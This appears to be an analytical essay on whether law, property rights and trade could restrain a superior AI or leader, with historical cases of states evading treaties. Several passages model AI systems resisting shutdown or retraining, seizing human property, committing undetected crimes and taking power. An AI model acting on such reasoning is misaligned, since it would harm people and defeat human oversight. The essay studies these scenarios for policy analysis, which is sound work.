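*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion from an assumption made by advocates of an AI race, that superintelligence would give the United States a decisive military advantage over other countries. If so, the few people in control of it would also have a decisive advantage over the rest of the United States, and liberal democracy would depend on their goodwill. Katzke and Futerman do not defend the assumption, so their argument is less persuasive to anyone who doubts that AI could overcome nuclear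 deterrents. But staging a coup is much easier than disarming a nuclear power, so a leader might be able to discard its own country's constitution well before it could safely ignore its treaties.

These arguments concern what leaders could do. Davidson and colleagues explicitly make no claim about how many would want to seize power, and they suspect that many would try only if an easy opportunity arose. People can also still constrain a leader by refusing to cooperate until machines have fully replaced them. Before then, the leader needs generals to accept the robots, legislators to pay for them and engineers to train them, though a war or other emergency could make all three groups less careful.

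The AI might refuse as well. Katzke and Futerman think it would have to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, for the same reason that soldiers should refuse illegal orders. Davidson and colleagues agree in principle but think this would be hard to specify, since in a constitutional crisis the authorities themselves disagree about what is legal. A leader who dismissed all human helpers would also depend entirely on AI systems. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a discussion of the same report, argues that anyone who attempted such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned systems to take power for themselves.

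It would be evidence for the prediction if governments bought armed robots that answered to a single office, or if a handful of executives had unmonitored access to a company's strongest models. Military AI systems that reliably refused unlawful orders from their own commanders would be evidence against it. None of these observations would show whether a particular leader wanted to break the rules.

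### Giving an AI something to lose

An AI system in the lead would have no human staff to replace, so something else would have to hold it to the law. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson argued that people should worry more about whether future robots obey the law than about the robots' values. He gave the example of someone choosing a country to retire to, who would look at prices and safety from theft, not at a survey of the inhabitants' values. Once robots are vastly more capable than people, he argued, humanity will be in a similar position, with savings but few skills to sell. He expected those savings to buy a comfortable life as long as the robots dealt with people under the same law they used among themselves.

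In a later post, *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson adds that people have spent millennia developing trade, contracts, law and treaties to keep the peace with others who look, talk and act differently. This history shows that peace does not require shared values, but it gives less reason to expect peace when one side is much more powerful. The retirement analogy also assumes that the hosts will keep applying their law to a guest who has nothing to offer, which is the point in doubt.

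In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Salib and philosopher Goldstein try to show why an AI might want to defeat humans. They start from current law, under which an AI system is its developer's property. A developer whose system shares 40% of the developer's goals would want to replace it with one that shares 80%. A system that is switched off or retrained achieves little of what it wanted, so it has reason to resist. People who catch it resisting have reason to act more forcefully, and each side ends up wanting to defeat the other first.

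Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual peace to mutual attack. The payoffs below are invented, and each pair lists the people's payoff first.

| | The AI leaves people alone | The AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People leave the AI alone | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| People attack | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

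If people leave the AI alone, it gets 5 by attacking and 3 by holding back. If they attack, it gets 1 by attacking too and 0 by holding back. It therefore attacks in either case. The people face the same payoffs, so they attack too, and both sides end up with 1 when they could have had 3.

Salib and Goldstein consider several ways to prevent conflict between humans and AI and reject most of them. Threatening the AI with punishment would do little to deter it, because it already expects people to switch it off. A legal right not to be switched off is hard to trust, because people cannot prove that they will still honour it as AI systems improve. A contract not to destroy each other would also fail, because the side that was destroyed could not sue.

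They propose that AIs should be able to make ordinary contracts, own property and sue. In episode *44* (Filan, 2025) of the podcast AXRP, Salib explains how a contract changes the incentives. A buyer who takes the goods without paying might gain 5. If the seller can sue, that gain falls to 2, which is less than the buyer would get from an honest deal, so the buyer pays and the seller doesn't need to go to court. People and AIs could trade in the same way, with people providing computing time in return for, say, a cure for one kind of cancer. These deals are small enough for courts to enforce, and the two sides can keep making them, whereas they can fight a war of destruction only once.

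Suppose trade brings each side 1 in every period, and a benefit loses a tenth of its value for each period of delay. Endless trade is then worth 10 in total, which raises the table's payoff from peace to 13 for each side. An AI that expects people to keep the peace now does better by keeping it too, since attacking would yield only 5. But an AI that expects people to attack still does better by fighting, which yields 1 rather than 0. With these numbers, trade turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which peace and war are both stable. Legal rights therefore make peace possible, but whether it happens depends on what each side expects the other to do.

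The interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked whether reputation could achieve the same without legal rights. Salib accepted that reputation matters a great deal in today's economy but thought it works best in close communities whose members deal with each other repeatedly. It also relies on law in the background. If a developer emptied its AI's digital wallet, the AI would have no grounds for complaint, because the money had always legally belonged to the developer.

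### Trade with someone you could rob

Salib concedes to Filan that the prisoner's dilemma disappears if an AI has nothing to fear from people. In the table, such an AI might get 5 from attacking even if people fought back, but only 3 from peace without trade. The prospect of trade is then its only reason for restraint. If trade is worth 10 in total, peace is worth 13, and the AI still prefers it to attacking. If human goods become less useful to the AI, so that trade brings it only 0.1 a period, or a total of 1, peace is worth 4 and the AI attacks.

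Much therefore depends on what people could still sell. Salib and Goldstein think human labour could stay valuable for longer than many expect. People may remain better at some tasks, and even after AIs surpass them at everything, an AI's time may be too valuable to spend on lesser work. If an AI can earn $1,000 in an hour of research, or use that hour to do bookkeeping that would take a person 20 hours, it saves money by hiring the person for less than $50 an hour. But if cheaper chips cut the value of the AI's hour to $10, it will pay at most 50 cents an hour. Some trade is still worthwhile at that price, but the wage may not be enough to live on, which is an objection Mohseni raises to arguments of this kind.

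An AI that could take everything and cared only about its own output would give a human bookkeeper's land and energy to a data centre if the data centre earned more than the bookkeeper's work saved.

If the claim about trade is right, AI systems and the companies running them will keep buying human work at decent prices after AI does that work better. People can test this prediction earlier than most in this field. A collapse in pay wherever AI outperformed people would be evidence against the claim. Steady pay would be only weak evidence for it, because today's companies also have to consider courts and human customers.

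### Why the number of AIs matters

The calculation so far considers one AI facing humanity. Katja Grace, in *Might law save us from uncaring AI?*, thinks it is a mistake to generalise from such a pair. In Grace's account, law is a promise by a very large group to side with whoever is being dominated in a smaller conflict. It could hold even among agents with no kindness, because anyone who wants to rob a minority must first recruit a majority, and each potential recruit might report the plot. If the robbery succeeds, the robbers belong to a smaller group that has shown it will turn on minorities, and any of them could be next. The victims' weakness hardly matters as long as many powerful agents fear the precedent.

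In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi asks why the other 49 American states don't take Alaska's wealth, which is about $1 trillion excluding federal property. They could strip Alaskans of their rights by amending the constitution, and they would easily win a civil war. Assadi thinks the main reason they don't is that nobody would trust property rights afterwards and the economy would collapse. Secure property is a focal point, an arrangement people settle on because each expects the others to do the same. It doesn't depend on affection or even on trade, so Assadi expects it to protect people after their labour has become worthless and they live entirely off investments. Salib and Goldstein's argument, by contrast, needs AIs that want to buy something from people.

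Assadi's main historical example is War Communism, the Soviet policy of 1918 to 1921. The Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned crops and tried to eliminate private trade, and Lenin retreated from the policy within a few years. The episode is good evidence that seizing everyone's property ruins an economy, but much weaker evidence that seizing the property of a single group that no longer produces anything would do the same.

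A simple calculation gives an idea of how much fear the argument requires. Let people own a share $h$ of all wealth, and let AIs that rob them divide the proceeds in proportion to what they already own. Each AI's wealth grows by a factor of $1/(1-h)$. If $p$ is the chance that the precedent later costs an AI everything it has, joining the robbery pays when

$$\frac{1-p}{1-h} > 1, \quad\text{or}\quad p < h$$

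If people own a tenth of the world, a 10% chance of being robbed next is enough to deter an AI from robbing them, and if they own a hundredth, a 1% chance is enough. Fear of setting a precedent therefore protects people better when they own less. They are most exposed while they still own nearly everything, though AIs may be too weak to take it at that stage. This calculation leaves out losses from fighting and damage to investment, which would both make robbery less attractive.

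Fear of setting a precedent would not deter AIs that see no precedent in taking from humans. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that nobody considers a farmer a thief for taking a hen's eggs. AIs could likewise respect one another's property and ignore people's without being inconsistent. They might also have better ways to establish trust, such as inspecting each other's minds or jointly building a third AI to represent them both. People could not use these methods, because they could not tell a trustworthy design from one that would cheat them.

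Unlike the hen, people are part of the legal system, since they wrote the law and hold the deeds to property. Yudkowsky and Soares address this difference in their other example, a city whose laws give mice most of the property and control of all the big decisions. They predict that the humans living there would soon hold almost all the real power, regardless of the law.

Assadi accepts that AIs could settle on a different focal point, such as respecting the property rights only of a single superintelligence, of agents with superhuman skill at coordination, or of AIs in general. The case for continuity fails if AIs would gain more than they lose by switching to one of these. Assadi expects them to lose a lot, because neural networks are opaque even to themselves and one side could hide a back door in a jointly built enforcer. Amazon is also far better at coordination than a man selling ice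 cream on a beach, and the man is still safe from it. But a government stronger than either of them protects the man, and it is an open question whether anything will protect people from AIs in the same way.

Grace's account partly explains why the two sides disagree. Robbing one group frightens others less if the victims are obviously separate from them, because the robbery then looks like a special case. Grace therefore hopes for a wide variety of robots and human-robot mixtures and warns against giving humans and AIs different laws. Assadi likewise thinks that denying AIs rights would make a coalition of AIs against people more natural. Current law already separates humans from AIs in the way both writers fear, because it lets people own property and treats AIs as property.

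Fear of setting a precedent can restrain a group of AIs that hold the lead together, but it would not restrain a single AI stronger than everyone else combined, which is how the holder of a decisive strategic advantage is defined. Such an agent already has its majority, as Grace puts it, and Assadi agrees that it would have no practical reason not to steal everything. Yudkowsky and Soares find it hard to say whether one AI will come to dominate.

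Assadi thinks a software-driven explosion in AI progress is unlikely. Let $r$ be the number of times that software efficiency doubles whenever cumulative research effort doubles. If $r$ is above 1, AI systems that do the research can keep accelerating their own progress, and if it is below 1 the acceleration dies out. Assadi puts the chance that $r$ has recently been above 1 at perhaps 50%, but the underlying figures come from years when developers were also adding chips and data. During a sudden acceleration, developers would not have time to build many more chips, and AIs would have to generate all their own data. Assadi therefore lowers the estimated chance of an explosion to 5–10%. An acceleration on a fixed stock of chips would be strong evidence against that view. The case for continuity would be stronger if several developers' systems stayed close in ability, and if those systems traded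 and sued in the same courts as people.

### Whether AIs must value the law for its own sake

All these arguments try to avoid relying on AIs to care about the law. Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates the idea with an AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. If it is about as capable as a person, theft or violence could get it imprisoned or deactivated, and then it would make no paperclips. If it can own property and trade, it can buy paperclips openly instead. Barnett accepts that this wouldn't work for an AI that valued stealing for its own sake, but thinks few possible agents are like that.

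Steven Byrnes replied in the comments on *Consider granting AIs freedom* that a competent AI will look for ways to evade or change any rule that stops it from getting what it wants. An AI that wants paperclips can get more of them by owning property, but it might get even more if a pandemic also struck at the right time. Byrnes imagines an AI whose human partners in a contract are doing their part badly. Making them fatally ill would double its wealth, on average, but carries a 40% chance of being caught. If being caught would cost it everything, its expected wealth after the crime is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 times its present wealth, so it goes ahead. On these numbers, the law deters it only if the chance of detection is above 50%.

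Barnett pointed out that people also have different preferences and mostly live in peace, and cited Fearon's work on why bargaining is usually better than war. Byrnes answered that bargaining doesn't prevent secret crimes, because an AI that would benefit from a pandemic may be unable to threaten one publicly. If it can make the threat, the bargain is extortion, and the AI could return five minutes later with a much larger demand.

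They also disagree about why people behave well. In Byrnes's view, almost everyone badly wants to fit in, so most people never seriously consider profitable crimes. Barnett replied that respect for property and contracts is mostly learned behaviour, which spread because it works, and that rational AIs facing similar problems should learn it too. Byrnes countered that keeping police and judges honest is fairly easy when 99% of them care about the rules, but would be far harder if nearly all of them were looking for a chance to break them. Grace had noticed the same gap in the evidence years earlier. People without empathy are almost as safe to be around as anyone else, but they live among people who have it, so their conduct is weak evidence of how people would behave in a society where nobody has it.

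Barnett's case is strongest under the conditions it specifies, where AIs have roughly human ability and could lose a fight. Once nobody can deactivate an AI, fear of deactivation can't restrain it, and an AI whose goal is to make paperclips would do best by taking everything. A lone AI in that position would keep the rules only if it valued them, or the people they protect, for their own sake. It would be useful to observe AI agents that can profit from breaking a rule and have good reason to think nobody will find out, since good conduct under supervision fits both views equally well.

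### Losing protection without a breach

An AI that respected the law might still help change it until it no longer protected people. *Superintelligence and Law*, an article forthcoming in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, predicts that AI agents will write, interpret and administer law. Hanson touched on the danger in 2009 when he compared robots to immigrants, who in a democracy might vote to overturn the law that lets existing residents prosper. Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs political rights, which they think are probably unnecessary. But corporations lobby and litigate without being able to vote. An AI with money could do the same, and one that drafted bills for busy legislators would have influence even if it owned nothing.

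Davidson and colleagues describe how a human leader could do this through what political scientists call backsliding, in which a head of state works within the system to remove checks on their own power. AI could find legal loopholes and plan winning campaigns. It could also do the work of exercising powers that governments have on paper but lack the staff to use, including against selected opponents. A government that relied on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to keep its citizens prosperous, much as governments with large oil revenues often become less accountable.

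Fear of setting a precedent offers little protection here. Grace uses "law" only for law that aims to stop people from dominating one another, and so counts a statute that permits theft from a minority as a breach of law. Such a statute would at least set an obvious precedent, but slower changes might alarm no one. For example, a 1% annual tax on a $300,000 house is $3,000. If demand from AI companies raised the value of the land until the property was worth $30 million, the tax would be $300,000 a year, and most owners would have to sell. They would get a fair price, and no AI would lose confidence in property. People could lose most of their land this way without anyone breaking or even amending a law. They would be rich at first, and how badly they fared would depend on what their money could still buy.

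People could stop the process as long as they controlled the legislature and the legislature controlled the machines. A series of legal changes that moved property or decisions away from people, and that voters tried and failed to reverse, would be evidence that they had lost control. A growing share of AI-drafted statutes would be much weaker evidence, and not enough by itself, because officials may read and reject the drafts. The best evidence against the prediction would be a legislature repealing a rule its AI advisers favoured and AI systems then complying with the repeal.

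## Historical cases of agreements after one side became far stronger

Legislatures have often helped strong states get out of promises to weaker partners. In each of the three cases below, a state made an agreement, grew much stronger than the other side, and then passed a domestic law that was hard to reconcile with the agreement.

These cases are well known because someone accused the stronger side of breaking its word, so they can show how a strong state gets out of a promise and what consequences it faces, but not how often strong states do it. They leave out promises that were kept, such as the 1977 agreement by the United States to hand the Panama Canal to Panama, which could never have taken it by force. The United States handed it over on schedule in 1999. The cases also leave out rules that a leader wrote for everyone, such as the American promise to exchange dollars for gold.

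### The United States and American Indian nations

Treaties with American Indian nations began as bargains between parties that could hurt each other. According to the Encyclopedia of the Great Plains, the colonising powers could not defeat the Indians militarily, so treaties were a practical alternative. *Governing the United States and Tribal Rights* recounts that George Washington, who feared a war with the tribes, ordered General Josiah Harmar to remove Americans who had settled on land that treaties guaranteed to Indians. Harmar evicted settlers, but more kept coming. At this stage the government was still willing to use soldiers against its own citizens to keep a promise. After 1812 the balance of population shifted towards the settlers, and treaties became a way to acquire land.

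The political scientist Arthur Spirling measured how the terms changed. For *U.S. treaty making with American Indians* (2012), he collected and digitised almost 600 treaties and agreements from 1784 to 1911 and compared their wording by computer. His method treats two documents as similar if they share many short strings of characters, then places all of them on the scale that best accounts for their differences. He found that this scale ran from mild treaties to harsh ones, in which the tribe gave up a lot of land and resources.

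Spirling asked whether institutions or relative power explained the change in terms. In 1871 Congress ended the president's right to negotiate treaties with tribes, which gave the House of Representatives more say. If institutions mattered most, the terms should have shifted around that date, but Spirling found little sign that they did. *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential* (Spirling, 2014), a short summary of the work, dates the turning point to the 1820s, when an increasingly powerful United States could drive harder bargains with weakening tribes.

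This is good evidence that a state demands more as it gets stronger, but weaker evidence about broken promises, because the scale measures what a tribe gave up on paper, not whether the government kept its side. American demand for land also grew along with American power, so the timing doesn't fully show which of the two led to harsher terms. Still, a leader that can obtain a new agreement every few years, on terms worse for the weaker side, has little need to break the old one.

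The law of 1871 also mattered because it ended the practice of recognising tribes as nations. American Indian magazine's *1871* describes the reasons its supporters gave. Ely Parker, the Commissioner of Indian Affairs and himself a Seneca, wrote that a treaty is a compact between sovereign powers, each with enough force to make the other comply. He called treaties with the tribes a farce because the tribes no longer had that force. Representative Aaron Sargent said that the United States might have made treaties with the great confederations of eighty or a hundred years earlier, but that "the whole thing is changed". Both men used the power shift problem to justify the law.

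Congress attached the ban on new treaties with Indian tribes to a spending bill, took no recorded vote on it and consulted no tribe. The ban did not openly cancel earlier treaties, and its text, still in force as the U.S. Code's *Future treaties with Indian tribes* (2012), says that no obligation under them is "invalidated or impaired".

In one of those earlier treaties, the Medicine Lodge treaty of 1867, the United States promised the Kiowa and Comanche that no sale of their shared land would be valid unless three quarters of the adult men signed. In 1892 federal commissioners collected 456 signatures for an agreement to divide the reservation into individual plots and sell the rest. The government's local agent certified that there were 562 adult men, which would have meant that 81% had signed. The Secretary of the Interior later found 639 men aged 21 or over on a payment roll, which left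 the agreement 23 signatures short. The Indians also complained that interpreters had told them the price was $2.50 an acre when it was about $1. According to the Supreme Court Historical Society's *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock (1901)*, most of the signatures were counterfeit. Congress approved a modified version anyway in 1900, in a bill whose title mentioned only a reservation in Idaho.

Lone Wolf, a Kiowa chief, sued and lost in the U.S. Supreme Court in *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903). The justices did not decide whether the signatures were genuine, because they thought it made no difference. They held that Congress could override an Indian treaty, and that courts had to presume Congress acted in good faith and could not inquire into its motives. They reasoned that if the three-quarters rule were binding, Congress could not act in an emergency whenever the Indians refused to agree. They called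 the loss of the reservation a "mere change in the form of investment" of tribal property. Between 1887 and 1934, Kiowa landholdings fell by more than 90%.

The Sioux had obtained the same three-quarters clause from a stronger position. The U.S. Supreme Court recounted their case in 1980. The Fort Laramie treaty of 1868 ended a war in which the Sioux leader Red Cloud had fought to keep settlers out, and it reserved the Black Hills of South Dakota for the Sioux. In 1874 an army expedition confirmed that the hills contained gold. The army at first kept prospectors away, but in November 1875 President Ulysses Grant decided that it should stop turning them back. A general passed on the order with instructions to carry it out quietly and keep it confidential.

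The Sioux defeated the U.S. Army at the Little Bighorn in 1876, but those who later surrendered lost their weapons and horses and depended on government food. The government's treaty obligation to feed them had expired in 1872, and Congress refused to pay for more food unless they gave up the Black Hills. Only a tenth of the adult men signed the agreement to do so, but Congress made it law in 1877.

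The United States compensated tribes for these breaches with money, long afterward. Tribes had no general right to bring treaty claims against it until 1946. The Kiowa, Comanche and Apache received $2 million in 1955. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award to the Sioux of $17.1 million plus interest since 1877. It rejected the presumption, which it had applied in Lone Wolf's case, that Congress had acted in good faith. Teaching American History's *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians* puts the total at about $105 million, which the Sioux refused to accept. That total was less than 0.02% of federal spending in 1980, so the prospect of paying it in full would hardly have deterred a government that wanted the gold.

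American courts have also enforced some of the promises themselves. In *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court considered treaties from the 1830s that guaranteed the Creek Nation a permanent home in what is now Oklahoma. The justices ruled five to four that the land, which includes most of Tulsa, was still a reservation for the purposes of federal criminal law, so the state could not prosecute Indians for crimes there. The majority accepted that Congress can break its treaties but said that it must do so clearly. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that passing such a law is hard by design and that courts should not spare legislators the embarrassment of passing one.

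The limits of these rights are still in dispute. *U.S. appeals court to hear two major Oklahoma tribal sovereignty cases* (Pablo, 2026) reports on two hearings that month, one on whether the Osage Nation still has a reservation and the other on the Creek Nation's authority over citizens of other tribes.

*McGirt* restrained Oklahoma much more than it restrained the United States, since Congress could reverse it with a plainly worded law. Having to word the law plainly is still some protection. The orders of 1875 were secret and the law of 1900 had a misleading title, which suggests that even a government with little to fear from the other side may prefer not to break its word in public.

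### Nuclear cooperation with Britain

Seventy years after it took the Black Hills, the United States dropped an agreement with a partner that it treated as an equal.

Britain at first led the United States in atomic bomb research. In 1941 a British committee concluded that a bomb was feasible, and a visiting British physicist reported that the American project was lagging. When President Franklin Roosevelt proposed in October that the two countries coordinate their work, Prime Minister Winston Churchill took two months to reply, and no coordination resulted. By early 1943 the American project was far larger, its managers had restricted what they told the British, and Churchill was now asking for cooperation.

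He obtained it in Quebec that August. In the text reprinted by the International Churchill Society (2023), the two governments agreed never to use the bomb against each other, and to use it against anyone else or pass information to third parties only if both consented. Britain accepted that the American president would decide how far it could profit from nuclear power after the war, so the terms already favoured the stronger side.

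Roosevelt and Churchill went further in September 1944. In a note signed at Hyde Park, New York, they agreed that full collaboration for military and commercial purposes would continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". The United States kept to the bargain while the war lasted. It asked for British consent before using the atomic bomb on Japan, and Britain gave it in July 1945.

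Within months the war was over, Roosevelt was dead and British voters had replaced Churchill with Clement Attlee. A later U.S. State Department paper traces a "new orientation" in Anglo-American atomic relations to the successful use of the bomb and Japan's surrender. The new American leaders knew little about what Roosevelt had promised. After his death the responsible officials had no authenticated copy of the Hyde Park text, and the Secretary of War had to ask the British for a photocopy, according to a note in the State Department's published records. In November 1945 President Harry Truman signed a new statement supporting full and effective cooperation. The following April he told Attlee that it did not oblige the United States to help Britain build a nuclear plant.

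Congress then barred the sharing of nuclear secrets with any foreign country, including Britain, in the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946, usually called the McMahon Act. The act's main purpose was to put the new technology under civilian control at home, but legislators had also become more anxious about secrecy after the discovery of a Soviet spy ring in Canada that included a British physicist.

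Almost none of the members of Congress who passed the McMahon Act knew that the wartime agreements existed. When Churchill showed McMahon the Quebec text years later, McMahon reportedly said that if he had seen it there would have been no McMahon Act. The agreement was nearly as secret in London. The Labour politician Herbert Morrison told the House of Commons that even the War Cabinet had not known of it (Hansard, 1954).

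Congress did not know about the promise to Britain, so it never made a decision to break it. The officials who knew could have told Congress but chose not to, and Truman signed the bill. Fear of a political backlash can hardly restrain a leader from breaking a promise that legislators and voters have never heard of. Private assurances from an AI company or government to a rival would have the same weakness once the people who gave them left their posts.

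Senior members of Congress learned of the Quebec Agreement in 1947 and were troubled most by Britain's veto over the use of American bombs. In January 1948 Britain gave up the veto and let the United States take a larger share of the uranium ore that the two countries controlled jointly, in return for a limited exchange of information. Its claim to the ore was one of the few things Britain still had to bargain with. In December 1950 Attlee flew to Washington, alarmed that Truman might use the bomb in Korea. Truman assured him in conversation that he would consult Britain first, but Truman's advisers made sure that he did not put it in writing.

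The United States suffered few consequences for this. Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested one in October 1952, so the Americans lost some influence over an ally and the two countries duplicated much work. But Britain needed American protection from the Soviet Union and could not risk retaliating. It let American bombers use its airfields in 1948 and joined NATO in 1949.

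Cooperation resumed in July 1958, under a treaty that lets the United States and Britain exchange nuclear materials, technology and information. Britain had successfully tested a thermonuclear design in November 1957, so it again had something to offer. The Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October, and the United States had become much keener to share scientific work with its allies. The two events came so close together that it is hard to tell whether Britain's test or American fear after Sputnik did more to restore cooperation.

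### The nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years. People who expect a leader in AI to be restrained often cite this period because the United States did not use its monopoly to conquer or disarm the Soviet Union.

The United States even offered to give up its nuclear monopoly. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, Truman's appointee to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mining. Violators would face swift punishment, and permanent members of the Security Council could not use their vetoes to escape it. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of those it had.

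The order of these steps was a serious obstacle. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspectors and give up its own bomb programme while the United States still had its weapons. If the arrangement collapsed halfway, the Americans would have kept their bombs, or at least the knowledge of how to make them. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order, in which states would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy those they had. Neither government could prove that it would carry out its part once the other had acted first. In December 1946 the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet agreement.

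Historians disagree about whether Baruch's offer was sincere. A government that wanted to keep its monopoly could have made the same offer if it expected a refusal. The plan is therefore only modest evidence that a leader would share a decisive technology, but it shows that the American government saw value in appearing willing.

The rejection of preventive war is better evidence. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime atomic bomb project, wrote in 1946 that if the United States were truly realistic, it would not let any country outside its firm alliances acquire nuclear weapons, and would destroy such a country's ability to make them. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control. Truman's government never adopted either idea, and an attack would have violated the United Nations Charter, which the United States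 had just helped to write. NSC-68, a government policy paper from 1950, rejected preventive war because most Americans would find it repugnant and because it probably wouldn't work.

The second reason makes the first hard to assess. The United States had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 two years later. In 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that a planned air offensive against 70 Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30–40%, but would not by itself make the country surrender or keep its army out of Western Europe. American leaders had a nuclear monopoly but not a decisive strategic advantage, so nobody knows what they would have done with one.

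American officials expected their nuclear monopoly to last several years longer than it did. American intelligence considered mid-1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Although the American stockpile was growing quickly, officials still made no plan to use the monopoly before it ended. This counts against the idea that a temporary lead necessarily tempts its holder to strike.

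### Hong Kong after the Joint Declaration

Britain was also the weaker party in the third case, although it had once been the stronger. It took Hong Kong Island from China in 1842 and leased most of the territory's land in 1898 for 99 years. As the lease neared its end, the two governments signed the Sino-British Joint Declaration in December 1984, under which Britain would hand over all of Hong Kong in 1997. China declared that Hong Kong would have a high degree of autonomy except in foreign affairs and defence, with its own legislature and independent courts that had the power of final judgment. China also promised that Hong Kong's way of life, rights and freedoms would remain unchanged for 50 years.

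China had little to gain militarily from waiting. Margaret Thatcher, then the British prime minister, later recalled that the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping told her in 1982 that he could take Hong Kong in an afternoon. But China came to need Hong Kong and foreign goodwill less. By World Bank figures, China's economy was a little over half the size of Britain's in 1984, but more than five times the size of Britain's in 2020. Hong Kong's economy equaled about 18% of mainland China's in 1997 and under 3% in 2020.

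China began to play down the Sino-British Joint Declaration well before 2020. In 2014 a British member of parliament, Richard Ottaway, reported that the Chinese embassy had told him the declaration covered only the period up to the handover. On 30 June 2017 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Lu Kang, called it a historical document that no longer had any practical significance and did not bind China in governing Hong Kong. Britain answered that the declaration was a treaty registered with the United Nations and remained in force.

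Exactly three years later, after months of mass protests in Hong Kong, the standing committee of China's national legislature passed a security law for the territory. The law covers secession, subversion, terrorism and collusion with foreign forces, and its maximum penalty is life imprisonment. Hong Kong's legislature had no vote on it, and the public first saw the full text when it came into force. Under the law, Hong Kong's chief executive chooses which judges may hear security cases, a new mainland security office operates outside local jurisdiction, and mainland courts can try some of the most serious cases.

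Britain called the law a clear and serious breach of the Joint Declaration. After China also changed Hong Kong's election rules in March 2021, Britain said that China was in ongoing non-compliance. The Chinese government denies any breach. It argues that national security is a matter for the central government in every country, that the policies in the declaration were China's own statement of intent and not a promise to Britain, and that Britain has had no right to supervise Hong Kong since 1997.

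The text supports Britain's view that China made a promise. China alone declared its policies in one paragraph, but both governments agreed in a later paragraph to implement them, and another makes the whole document and its annexes binding. The text is less clear on security, since it reserves defence for Beijing and leaves public order to Hong Kong without mentioning subversion or secession. Even so, trials in mainland courts seem hard to reconcile with a promise that Hong Kong's courts would have the final say. A court is unlikely to settle the matter, because the declaration has no arbitration clause and China does not accept the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice.

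China did face consequences. Britain suspended its extradition treaty with Hong Kong and offered residence to Hong Kong people with a special British passport, and well over 100,000 have moved. The United States ended Hong Kong's trade privileges and imposed sanctions on officials. "One country, two systems", which Beijing had also offered Taiwan, became even less attractive there. But at the United Nations Human Rights Council in 2020, 53 countries supported the national security law and 27 criticised it, and companies raised more money by listing shares in Hong Kong that year than the year before.

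Hong Kong's own government had proposed an earlier security law in 2003, but withdrew it, with Beijing's acceptance, after about half a million people marched against it. China was much poorer then, and Hong Kong mattered more to its economy. But the protests of 2019 were also larger and more violent, and Xi Jinping's government was less tolerant of dissent everywhere in China, so China's greater power is only one of several possible reasons Beijing acted differently later.

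### How much the leaders still needed others

Each of these leaders still had at least one rival. The United States faced the Soviet Union after 1945, and China faces the United States. The American government came closest to a decisive lead in its dealings with the tribes. By the end of the nineteenth century, the tribes could no longer threaten it, and no foreign power would fight for them. They also lost far more than Britain did and waited much longer for any redress.

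One would expect this if leaders keep promises mainly to those they need. But race and the demand for land could explain it equally well. Officials who regarded Indians as "helpless and ignorant wards", in Parker's words, would probably have treated them worse than they treated the British even if both had been equally weak. How well the tribes compare to people facing a superior AI depends on whether the AI would regard those people as partners or as wards.

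Having rivals did not always make a leader more likely to keep its promises. Fear of Soviet spies helped the McMahon Act pass Congress, and Beijing defended the security law partly as a response to foreign interference. A leader without rivals would have less reason to hide secrets from its allies, but also less reason to maintain those alliances. Every state in these cases had rivals throughout, so the cases cannot show which effect would matter more.

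## The United States and the international order it built

The United States did more than any other state to write the rules of trade, finance and security that followed the Second World War, and the collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 left it without a rival of comparable strength. *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences* (Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth, 2009) reports that the United States produced 46% of the combined output of the seven major powers in 2006 and accounted for 66% of their military spending. How it has treated its own rules is the closest thing to a test of what a leader far stronger than its rivals does with an order it built.

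### Why a lone superpower might want change

Power transition theory assumes that the strongest state is content, and Ikenberry and colleagues note that research on why states become dissatisfied has dealt almost entirely with weaker ones. As a reason to doubt that assumption, they cite the political scientist Robert Gilpin, who wrote in 1981 that a leading state will try to change the international system if it expects to gain more than it would lose. The United States had less to lose from seeking change once its only serious rival was gone, so by Gilpin's reasoning it should have become more willing to revise the rules.

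In *The Remaking of a Unipolar World*, Jervis (2006) found it odd that the United States, the state with the largest stake in the international system, was behaving like a revolutionary one. He explained this partly by its position. No other state could stop it, and its interests reached so far that trouble anywhere seemed to threaten them, much as the Roman Empire kept acquiring new frontiers to defend. In later work, Jervis added that people worry more about the future when they have more to lose.

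Jervis's argument about law is the most relevant to promises. A legal system applies the same rules to every state, but a lone superpower does things that no other state does. Its troops take on the hardest fighting, and its enemies have the most to gain from embarrassing it in court. George W. Bush's government rejected the International Criminal Court, which tries people for war crimes, and claimed a right to preventive war that it denied to others. Jervis thought a state in this role is unlikely to follow any fixed set of rules, because it cannot foresee every case in which it may have to act.

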